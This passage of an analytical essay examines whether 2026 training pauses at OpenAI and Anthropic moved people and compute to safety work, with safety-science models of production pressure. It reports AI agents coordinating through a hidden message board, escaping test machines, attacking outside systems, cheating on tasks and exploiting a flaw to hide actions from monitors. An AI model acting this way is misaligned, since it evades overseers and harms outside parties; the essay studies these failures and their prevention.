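- jailbreaks, in which a user tricks the model into helping with something harmful
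- prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions hidden in text it is reading

Five automated researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In every round, each researcher read the earlier results, proposed a training method and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then ran three to five public tests and calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on each. It took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that brought no improvement on just one test scored zero overall. The team rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

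The automated researchers made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their best method also beat the original model on a test they had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human one, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not see how their ideas performed and try again. The best automated method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead was luck. The human participants may also not have been the strongest in the field.

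The cost difference matters more for staffing than the contest does. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic pays its human researchers $150 an hour. Five automated researchers working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. The $960 excludes the chips for training the small models.

In another experiment, the team used a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and raised its score on simulated conversations to 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The conversations covered only the same ten faults, so the two versions may differ more in other ways.

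AI labor seems to relieve the shortage of researchers for faults that can already be measured, and a company can buy it at the current pace of capability progress. It could help less with faults that have no test, because the automated researchers would have no measure to improve. Chen and colleagues also point out that harder faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Each experiment would then take much longer than 30 minutes, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A company that used AI labor for both safety and capability work could therefore do more safety work each month but less for each step in capability.

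The timing of a slowdown also matters. A long pause in 2023 would probably have delayed models as strong as Opus 4.8. Now that they exist, a company can use them for safety research while it holds back the next model.

AI labor could also help with operational safety, particularly where there are more logs than people can read. An AI monitor scanned all 1,601 of the automated researchers' attempts for cheating, and Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious ones in full. Together they found 39 cases (2.4 percent), most of which involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. OpenAI's staff might have traced the July attack sooner with a system like this. But the monitor checked each run only after it had ended, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. People would also have to act on the monitor's findings, and those who received the 27 June alert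 let the test continue.

### Why operational safety and alignment research stall for different reasons

Knowledge is probably not the main limit on operational safety work. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A company can only do that if its engineers already know how to fix most of what it finds, or can get the fixes from AI systems. But the employee who told TIME that nobody can patch everything was right about the most inventive models, and that limit will matter more as models improve.

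The low priority that companies give operational safety seems to limit it most, with a lack of staff capacity close behind. OpenAI's executives turned down requests for better monitoring, and its staff could not keep up with the tests they were already running. This ranking is uncertain because most of the evidence concerns one company, and much of it comes from people who had disagreed with their managers. Engineers whose only complaint is overwork seldom talk to reporters, so news coverage probably exaggerates the role of low priority.

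The limits on alignment research vary more from problem to problem. Work on faults with good tests has been short of researchers' time, and AI labor is starting to relieve that shortage. Work on other problems, such as finding out whether a model has hidden goals, is probably limited mainly by lack of knowledge. Low priority within a company can still hold this work back before lack of knowledge does, as it did for Leike's team, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

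The limits on alignment research are more uncertain than those on operational safety, because nobody can tell how close researchers are to a method they have not found. If an alignment team had several times its usual compute for a year and still made little progress on its hardest problems, the case for a slowdown would depend on whether researchers needed more time to think.

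## What happened to safety work when AI companies slowed down in 2026?

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Anthropic halted some of its testing and training, and later postponed its next model. These halts are the closest thing to an experiment on whether slowing down helps safety work, since no company has run one. They show where some of the people and compute went, but it is harder to tell why, because most of the halts began just after something had gone badly wrong.

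### The July incidents and their causes

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. Their test machines were not supposed to have internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in an earlier training run began leaving messages for one another on that service on 12 May, and on 26 May an agent used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this before the end of May. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The people in charge of the response did not know about the message board. By 8 July the agents had a new one, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

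The company's first warning therefore came about six weeks before the attack, a month earlier than the 27 June alert that its responders investigated.

Much of the trouble came from test questions that may have had no answer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents kept trying and looked for answers elsewhere. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in if it had run them on these tests. This estimate is probably a little generous, because the company has since used what it knows about the agents' actions to improve its monitoring.

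Anthropic's incidents were simpler. On three occasions its models got into real computer systems from an outside partner's test environment, where someone had left an internet connection open by mistake. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, and one made-up target had the same name as a real website, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then reported an incident in which it had deliberately given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests, most by Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

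The table sorts the main causes by whether haste, missing knowledge or plain misconfiguration explains them best. One cause fits none of these.

| What went wrong | Best explanation | Would a slower schedule have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not run its existing monitors on the tests | Haste | Probably, if executives refused closer monitoring because of release dates, as two employees say |
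| Agents exploited software flaws that nobody knew about | Missing knowledge | Only if staff had used the time to hunt for such flaws |
| OpenAI's models cheated and would not give up on impossible tasks | Missing knowledge | Partly: staff could have removed the tasks, but had no sure way to train out the habit |
| What one OpenAI team saw in May did not reach the people who handled the July crash | Poor communication | Probably not |
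| Someone left an internet connection open in a partner's test environment | Misconfiguration | Perhaps, although checking the connection before each test takes little time |
| Anthropic added training environments faster than it could check them | Haste | Yes |

Some protection was available with almost no delay. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls. Testers deliberately leave such protections off to find out what a model can do without them, so monitoring the test and isolating it from outside systems become more important.

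Anthropic's trouble with training environments began well before July. Its automated tools flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one, and by the spring of 2026 staff couldn't filter or fix problems as fast as they arrived. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer.

Anthropic tested whether training on such environments could lead to incidents like those of the summer. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. They then put the model into simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. It tended to break out of its simulated test machine and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as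 much. Training only on bad environments is far worse than any normal training run, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect, but it does support Amodei's view that imperfect filtering was partly to blame.

### What OpenAI stopped

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then reviewed each piece of halted work to decide what could restart. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

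The halt was partial, and smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost OpenAI $4 million to $15 million.

Engineers used the time to isolate test machines more strongly, cut back standing access to systems and remove shared services that agents might exploit. They also extended the monitors, which before July had concentrated on large RL runs and on the models OpenAI's staff used. OpenAI then required monitors on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all RL training and testing with tools. It required them whenever Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released, used tools.

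OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This requirement to pause may matter more than the speed of the alert. On 27 June, the responders had an alert but let the test continue. The new rule would have required them to justify continuing the test rather than stopping it. A company can make this change without hiring anyone or delaying a model.

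OpenAI estimates that the monitors use about 20 percent as much compute as the activity they watch, so a company with a fixed number of chips would have to give up a sixth of that activity to run them. If the company lost a sixth of all its capability compute this way, a six-month capability step would take about 17 days longer under Gan's square-root rule. The real delay should be smaller, because the monitors watch models while they act, and models don't act during the first stage of training. This is the clearest case of compute moving to safety in 2026. OpenAI also meant the change to outlast the pause, since it made monitoring a condition of running these models.

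The halt also stopped some safety work. In August, many of Astra's training runs and tests were still waiting for OpenAI to move them into the secured environments. The company gave priority to safety and alignment work, which would not have been waiting if it had continued as normal. OpenAI did not publish how much safety work had stopped or for how long.

OpenAI wrote that it had redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, but did not say how many. Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a Bloomberg podcast in September that the company had slowed several runs and put its processes through a very painful overhaul. He also called allocating compute the hardest problem at OpenAI, which suggests that safety teams had to compete for any chips that the pause freed.

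### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's first halt affected only safety work. After the July incidents, it suspended outside testing of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly suspended its own tests too. These tests measure how dangerous a model is, so for a while the company knew less about its newest models than it otherwise would have.

Anthropic used the pause in outside testing to build a tool that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test, ends the test and alerts a person. Staff also used automated monitors to search the records of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken through the company's own test software to reach outside resources. They did find misconfigurations that models had exploited, though none had led to harm outside the test machines. Before outside testing resumed, Anthropic asked its partners to verify that each test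 environment was sealed, confirm that each task had a solution and monitor the tests as they ran.

Anthropic also paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. By 31 August most RL training had resumed, but some environments were still paused because nobody had reviewed them by hand. Reviewers' time was limiting both safety and capability work here, so extra reviewers would have helped with both.

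Anthropic's largest transfer of staff was part of a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which its security team began in early April, more than three months before the July incidents became public. It was unrelated to these halts, although the August announcement can easily be read as connecting them. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its protection, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) or RL for a time to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

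Product teams stopped developing most new features to make room for safety work. The effort therefore came mostly from product development, and only partly from the work that makes models more capable. Gan's calculations suggested that a company could do more safety work this way without slowing its research. April is an imperfect example because, by Amodei's account, Anthropic was also holding back Mythos at the time.

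Anthropic concedes that the push's biggest gap was tests run by outside partners, where the three break-ins happened. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only checked a sample of the records afterwards. If the 150 engineers stayed for about two and a half months, they did roughly 375 person-months of work, yet one person assigned to check the partners' internet connections might have done more to prevent the break-ins.

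A smaller halt that same April better supports the case for slowing down. Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that ran them. Since no new environments were being added, it asked the people who had built the existing ones to test and repair them. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and ways to cheat, and put each one back only after someone had fixed it.

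The freeze met several of the conditions for a slowdown to help. The people who had been adding to the backlog stopped, they had the skills to reduce it without months of retraining, and managers told them what to do with the time. The freeze is also one of the few cases from 2026 with a published result, although Anthropic gave no figure for how many faults its reviewers would have caught in an ordinary month. The reviewers did not catch every flaw, and Anthropic suspects that the remaining ones contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July.

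### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company paused training again and announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

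OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training and testing into offline environments during the pause and had its strongest models try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured OpenAI services. Some of these weaknesses let them leave their test machines, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI reports that the agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors, a reassuring result reprinted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. After engineers made the necessary repairs, OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

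The second pause suggests that the safety work begun in the first was far from finished when the largest run restarted. Two months of hardening had not closed every route out, and a simple configuration error caused another incident. The second pause also supports the premise that extra safety work on present models is still worthwhile, since attackers working for OpenAI needed less than two weeks to find serious new vulnerabilities.

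AI agents can make use of even a short pause because, unlike engineers who are new to network security, they can start testing a company's defences almost at once, using chips that its training runs have left idle. OpenAI said its testing used a lot of compute. An 11-day pause plausibly freed capacity for some of this testing, although the company could also have bought more capacity or diverted it from its products.

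At the end of September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, which relied on The Wall Street Journal, reported another delay. OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within authorised limits in internal tests. This delay kept the model from the public, but it did not by itself free the engineers who were training the next one.

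### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and OpenAI soon promised the same. These evaluators can add to safety work even without a slowdown, because the AI companies don't employ them. They might also be able to check whether a slowdown had the effects a company said it would.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. In October they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not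 verified the repairs.

Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. thezvi welcomes this but thinks neither company has fully kept the promise. According to thezvi, the evaluators lack full employee-like access because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect and finds the arrangement expensive and annoying.

METR had also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was now helping with the work, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company can therefore pause several times in a year and still progress faster than it did the year before. If a capability step took six months in 2025, it would take three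 at the new rate. A six-week delay would bring that to four and a half months, which still leaves safety staff less time per step than before.

### Anthropic postpones its next model

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would move the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The delay was still in force on 3 December. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which will recover part of the lost time.

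Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time in the industry because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 percent that day. The rise is weak evidence of how investors value safety because, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the shares by the close.

This delay came with the most detailed account so far of where staff were moved. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. A hundred people would do about 150 person-months of work in six weeks, less than half the rough figure for the April push. They will do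 much more if they stay after pretraining starts, and Anthropic has not announced when they will return to their previous work.

The company also began training and running its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, and replacing outside software with its own. It is reviewing its RL environments and pretraining data again to improve alignment.

Anthropic's other new measure is a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Mynavi News reports that staff can still use the model for security and safety research if the company judges it safe for internal use. This goes further than an ordinary pause because it reserves the new model for safety work, while a pause would let managers use it for anything. But the period is much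 shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can check any of this, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and the company decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay on 26 October, telling investors in its share sale filing that it had postponed pretraining for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, with one new model in September and two in early November, so customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown.

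### Did the pauses free the staff, or did the incidents?

People and compute did move to safety work in 2026. The halts and the transfers line up as follows.

| Episode | What stopped | What moved to safety work | Did a public incident come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to RL environments for about a month; most new product features | The environments' builders; about 150 product engineers; some researchers | No |
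| OpenAI, July and August | RL training of models for release for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | An unknown number of staff; compute for monitoring | Yes |
| Anthropic, July and August | Tests of hacking ability; riskier RL environments for several weeks | No separate figure | Yes |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of frontier models for 11 days | AI agents that tested its defences | Yes |
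| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model for at least six weeks | Dozens of technical staff, with more than 100 to follow | No, according to Amodei |

In three of the five episodes, an incident came first and could have caused both the pause and the transfers. A company whose agents have just broken into another company will put engineers on security whether or not it stops training. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about scaling up safely. Congress and the press were also watching. These cases don't show what OpenAI would have done if it had slowed down without an incident or outside scrutiny.

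The two Anthropic episodes without a public incident are more informative, but neither is conclusive. In April, managers seem to have decided to improve security and then stopped other work to free staff for it. The same may be true of November. Moving dozens of specialists out of pretraining and RL would delay a model even if nobody had planned a delay, so the transfers may have caused part of the slowdown. Advocates of slowing down usually expect the slower schedule to free the staff instead.

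The pauses still had some benefits. The April freeze gave engineers a chance to rebuild a training system, which is hard to do while dozens of runs are using it. OpenAI's July halt kept unsafe runs from continuing while staff repaired the environments around them. Both benefits came from stopping a particular activity, so a general slowdown, such as one caused by a shortage of funds or chips, would not necessarily provide them.

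The most useful data companies could publish to separate the two explanations would be the date of each transfer and the team each person came from. If people transfer because a pause has freed them, most should come from teams whose work has stopped, arrive after it stops and leave when it restarts. If they transfer because of an incident, some should also come from teams that are still busy, and many should stay after training resumes. OpenAI's product teams kept working through August, so comparing how many engineers moved to security from those teams and from the paused RL teams would be a fair test.

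Figures on results are even scarcer than figures on staff. Incident counts are a poor measure because they rise when a company looks harder. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after a broad review of past activity that it began in July. A company that looked less carefully would have found fewer to notify. For a better measure, companies could have the same AI agents attack the same defences before and after a pause, and publish how often the agents escaped each time. The average time between finding a flaw and fixing it would also help, as would the share of tests monitored live. These figures would still need to be compared with the same figures from a company that had a similar incident and kept training.

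## Why does time pressure push out prevention?

OpenAI's executives refused closer monitoring of their tests because of release dates, and Anthropic added training environments faster than its staff could check them. Researchers who study factories and accidents have seen similar choices for decades. They usually blame *production pressure* (the push from deadlines, rivals or revenue to deliver sooner or more) rather than careless managers. Under this pressure, people make many small decisions that take time away from prevention, and most of these decisions seem sensible to them. The researchers' models also help predict what happens when the pressure eases, which advocates of slowing AI progress need to know.

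### Drift towards the limit of safe work

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes everyday work as movement within three boundaries. Past the first, costs are so high that the organisation fails financially. Past the second, the workload is more than people can or will take on. Past the third, they lose control of the work's hazards.

Rules leave workers much choice about how and when to do a task, so workers keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Two pressures push these variations in a consistent direction. Managers press for efficiency, which moves work away from the cost boundary, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from the workload boundary. Both move work towards the limit of safe performance, and somebody eventually crosses that limit unless something counters these pressures.

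Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, which hide the drift. Someone who skips a check sees no harm as long as the other layers hold. Whether the shortcut is safe depends on what equally busy people in other departments have skipped. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the operator had moved the ship to a port with a different berth while pressing its crew for time. Each decision saved somebody money or effort, but nobody involved could see how the decisions combined.

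OpenAI's July incident fits this description fairly well. The missing monitors and the overlooked message board were gaps in different layers of protection, and both stayed open until after the attack.

Rasmussen's model is hard to test, though. He relies partly on court reports about disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, and there are no such reports about organisations that resisted the same pressures. It is also hard to measure how close a company is to the boundary before it has an accident. The model gives a good reason to expect pressure to erode prevention, but it can't predict how much prevention a given slowdown would restore.

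### The capability trap

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), Repenning and Sterman ask why companies abandon improvement methods that work. They studied more than a dozen cases over ten years, in industries from cars to oil, and found that many firms had fallen into what they call the *capability trap*. "Capability" here means a process's usable output per hour of work, not the capability of AI models, so *process quality* is a clearer term.

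Staff have a fixed amount of time, which they can spend producing things or improving the process, for example through maintenance, training or finding out why defects occur. Improvement work gradually raises the quality of the process, which otherwise declines as machines age and procedures go out of date.

When output falls short of its target, a manager can ask people to work harder or to improve the process. Harder work raises output the same day. Improvement takes a few months in a simple machine shop and can take several years in product development, and some attempts fail. Most managers therefore ask for harder work. Once people have no more hours to give, they take time from improvement. Output rises again at first because process quality takes months to fall. When it falls, output drops below the target, and the manager asks for still more work.

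A made-up team has 100 hours a week and needs to spend 20 of them on upkeep to hold process quality steady at one unit of output per hour. Without upkeep, quality falls 5 percent a month.

| What the team does | Hours of upkeep | Output per hour of production | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps up the process | 20 | 1.00 | 80 |
| Drops upkeep, first week | 0 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Still no upkeep after 5 months | 0 | 0.77 | 77 |
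| Still no upkeep after 12 months | 0 | 0.54 | 54 |
| Then goes back to the old routine | 20 | 0.54 | 43 |
| Or doubles the old upkeep | 40 | 0.54, rising | 32, rising |

For four months, dropping upkeep looks like a success. If the team returns to its old routine after a year, output stops falling but stays at a little over half its original level. To recover, the team has to spend more than 20 hours on upkeep, which lowers output further before raising it. If 40 hours raised quality by 5 percent a month, the team would take about a year to recover its original output. For the first five months it would produce less than if it had kept neglecting upkeep, so a manager who judged the effort after one quarter would probably cancel it.

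Managers also learn the wrong lesson from the early gains. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager who thinks the staff are slacking demands more output, and each person finds six more productive hours a week. Two come from shorter breaks and less web browsing, and four come from skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees only the extra output and overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. When quality falls months later, the manager concludes that people are slacking again. Staff make this worse by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone concealed known defects, hoping someone else's would be discovered first.

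Two cases suggest that companies under time pressure can make time for prevention. In 1991 Du Pont, a chemicals company, found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best firms in its industry, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time. Mechanics were so busy with breakdowns that they had little time to prevent them. A team at the company built a game in which employees ran a simulated plant and saw within hours what happened when they neglected maintenance. At plants that had adopted the new approach by the end of 1993, maintenance costs fell an average of 20 percent, but they rose 7 percent at 23 comparable plants. The plants that joined early may have had keener managers, so the gap could exaggerate the approach's effect.

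BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Maintenance costs there rose by 30 percent in the first six months, but the managers had seen this happen in the game, so they carried on. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell by three-quarters. These figures come largely from conference talks about the programme, and the speakers had good reason to present it favourably.

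Most of this evidence concerns maintenance and product quality. Accident prevention may suffer more from the same pressures, because managers get less warning when it is neglected. A neglected pump breaks down and interrupts production, whereas a badly isolated test machine keeps producing results until an AI agent escapes from it.

The trap may also be worse in companies that develop several products at once, as AI companies do. *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* presents a model in which last-minute rescues of troubled projects become self-reinforcing, and concludes that such companies are far more vulnerable to this than people appreciate. If engineers leave the early stages of one project to rescue another, their own project may need rescuing later. Delaying one AI model would do little to break this cycle if its engineers went to rescue the next product launch.

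### What a lighter load does to a queue

The work of answering alerts has no long improvement cycle, but it has a different problem, which is that waiting times grow very quickly when people are almost fully busy. The simplest model of a queue has one server, who could be an engineer reviewing security alerts. Alerts arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies randomly around an average. The *load* is the share of the engineer's time that the alerts fill. The average wait before the engineer starts on an alert, measured in units of the average time per alert, is

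load / (1 − load).

For an engineer who works 40 hours a week and needs an average of one hour per alert, the formula gives these figures.

| Alerts per week | Load | Average wait in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1 |
| 32 | 80% | 4 |
| 36 | 90% | 9 |
| 38 | 95% | 19 |
| 39 | 97.5% | 39 |

Reducing an engineer's alerts from 38 a week to 32 cuts the work by 16 percent and the wait by 79 percent, from 19 working hours to 4. For an engineer with only 20 alerts a week, removing the same six shortens the wait by less than half an hour. A slowdown can therefore greatly improve incident response in an overloaded team but barely change it in a team with time to spare.

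A company could get about the same improvement without slowing down. If better tools let the engineer handle each alert in 16 percent less time, the load would also fall from 95 to 80 percent. The wait would fall slightly more than it would from slowing down, because each alert ahead in the queue would take less time. Hiring a second engineer would also help.

The formula gives the long-run average, which the backlog takes time to reach after a cut in alerts. With 38 alerts a week, an average of about 18 are waiting. After a cut to 32, the engineer has eight spare hours a week and needs just over two weeks to clear those 18. If no new alerts arrived, clearing them would take 18 hours, which is one reason to stop a test completely during an incident rather than scale it down.

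One misbehaving agent can set off dozens of alerts within an hour, and such clusters make waits longer than they would be if alerts arrived independently. Slowing capability progress by a given percentage also doesn't reduce alerts by the same percentage, because models already in use keep producing them. OpenAI probably increased the number of alerts its staff had to read when it extended its monitors to more training and testing.

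### When the backlog itself slows people down

*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models how a backlog of interruptions affects how well people work, whereas the engineer in the queue model works at the same speed whether two alerts are waiting or two hundred. Interruptions are unexpected events that stop people from finishing what they were doing. People in Rudolph and Repenning's model know how to handle every interruption, but each one takes some thought, and unhandled ones pile up.

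One of the cases behind the model is the collision of two Boeing 747s on the runway at Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people. A bomb at another airport had diverted both planes. The KLM crew were close to their legal limit on working hours, cloud was drifting across a runway too narrow for easy turns, and messages from the control tower were garbled. None of these problems was very unusual. As they accumulated, the crew noticed less and communicated less clearly, until the captain took off without permission.

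In the model, people normally resolve ten interruptions a minute and want to clear whatever is waiting within one minute. Stress is the speed they would need to do this divided by their normal speed, so it is 1.5 when 15 interruptions are waiting. Moderate stress makes people faster, but beyond a certain level it makes them slower and more prone to error. Psychologists call this relationship the Yerkes-Dodson law.

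As long as more stress makes people work faster, they clear a growing pile of unresolved interruptions. Once more stress slows them down, this safeguard weakens. The tipping point is the pile size at which people have slowed down so much that they resolve interruptions only as fast as new ones arrive. Above it, the pile grows, people slow down further, and performance collapses.

Rudolph and Repenning tested the model with short surges. When they doubled the rate of interruptions for one minute, the simulated team worked faster and soon recovered. When they instead raised the rate by 120 percent for one minute, the team seemed to cope at first but collapsed long after the rate had returned to normal. The more spare capacity a team usually has, the larger the surge it can absorb, and a team already at its maximum can collapse after the slightest disturbance.

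They then varied the rate at random around a constant average. With small variations, the team coped for the whole run. When the variations were twice as large, it coped for more than 50 minutes, then passed the tipping point and collapsed within a few more minutes. Over thousands more simulations, even teams facing the least variation lasted from 78 to 15,000 minutes. A long run without an accident is therefore weak evidence that a team has enough spare capacity.

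The model applies better to people in a control room than to a whole company. Studies tend to support the Yerkes-Dodson law when people face intense time pressure for minutes or hours, but studies of stress over weeks or months often do not, and some critics doubt the law as a whole. The model also doesn't cover problems that nobody has seen before. It plausibly explains how a few people on call could mishandle too many alerts at once, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI's responders were overloaded when they misjudged the 27 June alert.

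Some lessons take very little time to apply. Rudolph and Repenning recommend fixed rules for moments when people are too busy to think well. Climbers on Everest, for instance, often agree in advance on a time when everyone must turn back, however close they are to the summit. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after serious alerts works the same way, since whoever is on call no longer has to weigh a release date against a vague worry under pressure.

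### Where the time goes when pressure eases

A slower schedule would give people time, but managers can fill that time with other work. In the successful programmes that Repenning and Sterman studied, leaders often set aside the time saved by early improvements to make further ones. Elsewhere, managers raised targets or cut staff as soon as they saw gains. One company set out to make product development 50 percent more productive and launched many new projects before the gains arrived. At Du Pont, company-wide job cuts weakened a maintenance programme that was already saving money. In Gan's calculations, a company simply sets safety's share of compute, but a company under production pressure also has to defend that share whenever a product falls behind.

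A short pause can help the made-up team in the capability trap, but the benefit lasts only if the team keeps doing upkeep afterward. After a year of neglect, the team stops production for a month and spends all its time on upkeep. At the rates assumed earlier, this raises output per hour by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.65. If the team then drops upkeep again, it loses the whole gain in less than four months. If it returns to 20 hours of upkeep a week, it keeps the gain but makes no further progress. Likewise, the repairs from Anthropic's April freeze would have a lasting effect on the backlog only if the company then added new training environments no faster than its reviewers could check them.

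A brief pause can have benefits that outlast it for a team that has passed its tipping point. If the team can handle its normal load, and the pause brings the pile of unresolved interruptions back below the tipping point, the team will recover even after interruptions return to their usual rate. But it needs help early because, as people slow down, the rate of new interruptions has to fall further before the pile starts to shrink. A reduction that would have been ample at the beginning may be too small an hour later. A team whose usual load is close to its maximum also remains vulnerable to the next surge.

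Prevention and quick responses compete for the same spare hours. An engineer whose alerts fall from 38 to 32 a week gains six hours. If the engineer adds six hours of prevention jobs to the same queue, the load returns to 95 percent and alerts wait as long as before. The engineer can instead put prevention aside whenever an alert comes in, which keeps the wait short but makes complicated prevention jobs hard to finish. Jobs that reduce future alerts, such as repairing a faulty detector, are the best use of the time because they lighten the load permanently.

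Rasmussen is more pessimistic about extra margin. When engineers move a system's normal operation further from the limit, people tend to adapt and use up the added margin. His examples are radar and anti-lock car brakes. Safety campaigns work only while they continue, because the pressures they counteract never stop. If he is right, a company that pauses and then returns to the same deadlines should expect the old shortcuts to come back.

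In his model, the effect of a slowdown depends heavily on its cause. An agreement that held back all rivals equally would weaken the pressure for speed. A shortage of money would bring the company closer to financial failure and make managers press harder for efficiency, so work could drift towards the safety limit faster. A company that slowed down alone might face both effects, with fewer deadlines but more anxious investors.

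He would rather show people where the limit is and let them practise working near it. OpenAI's break-out tests in September did something like this for its engineers.

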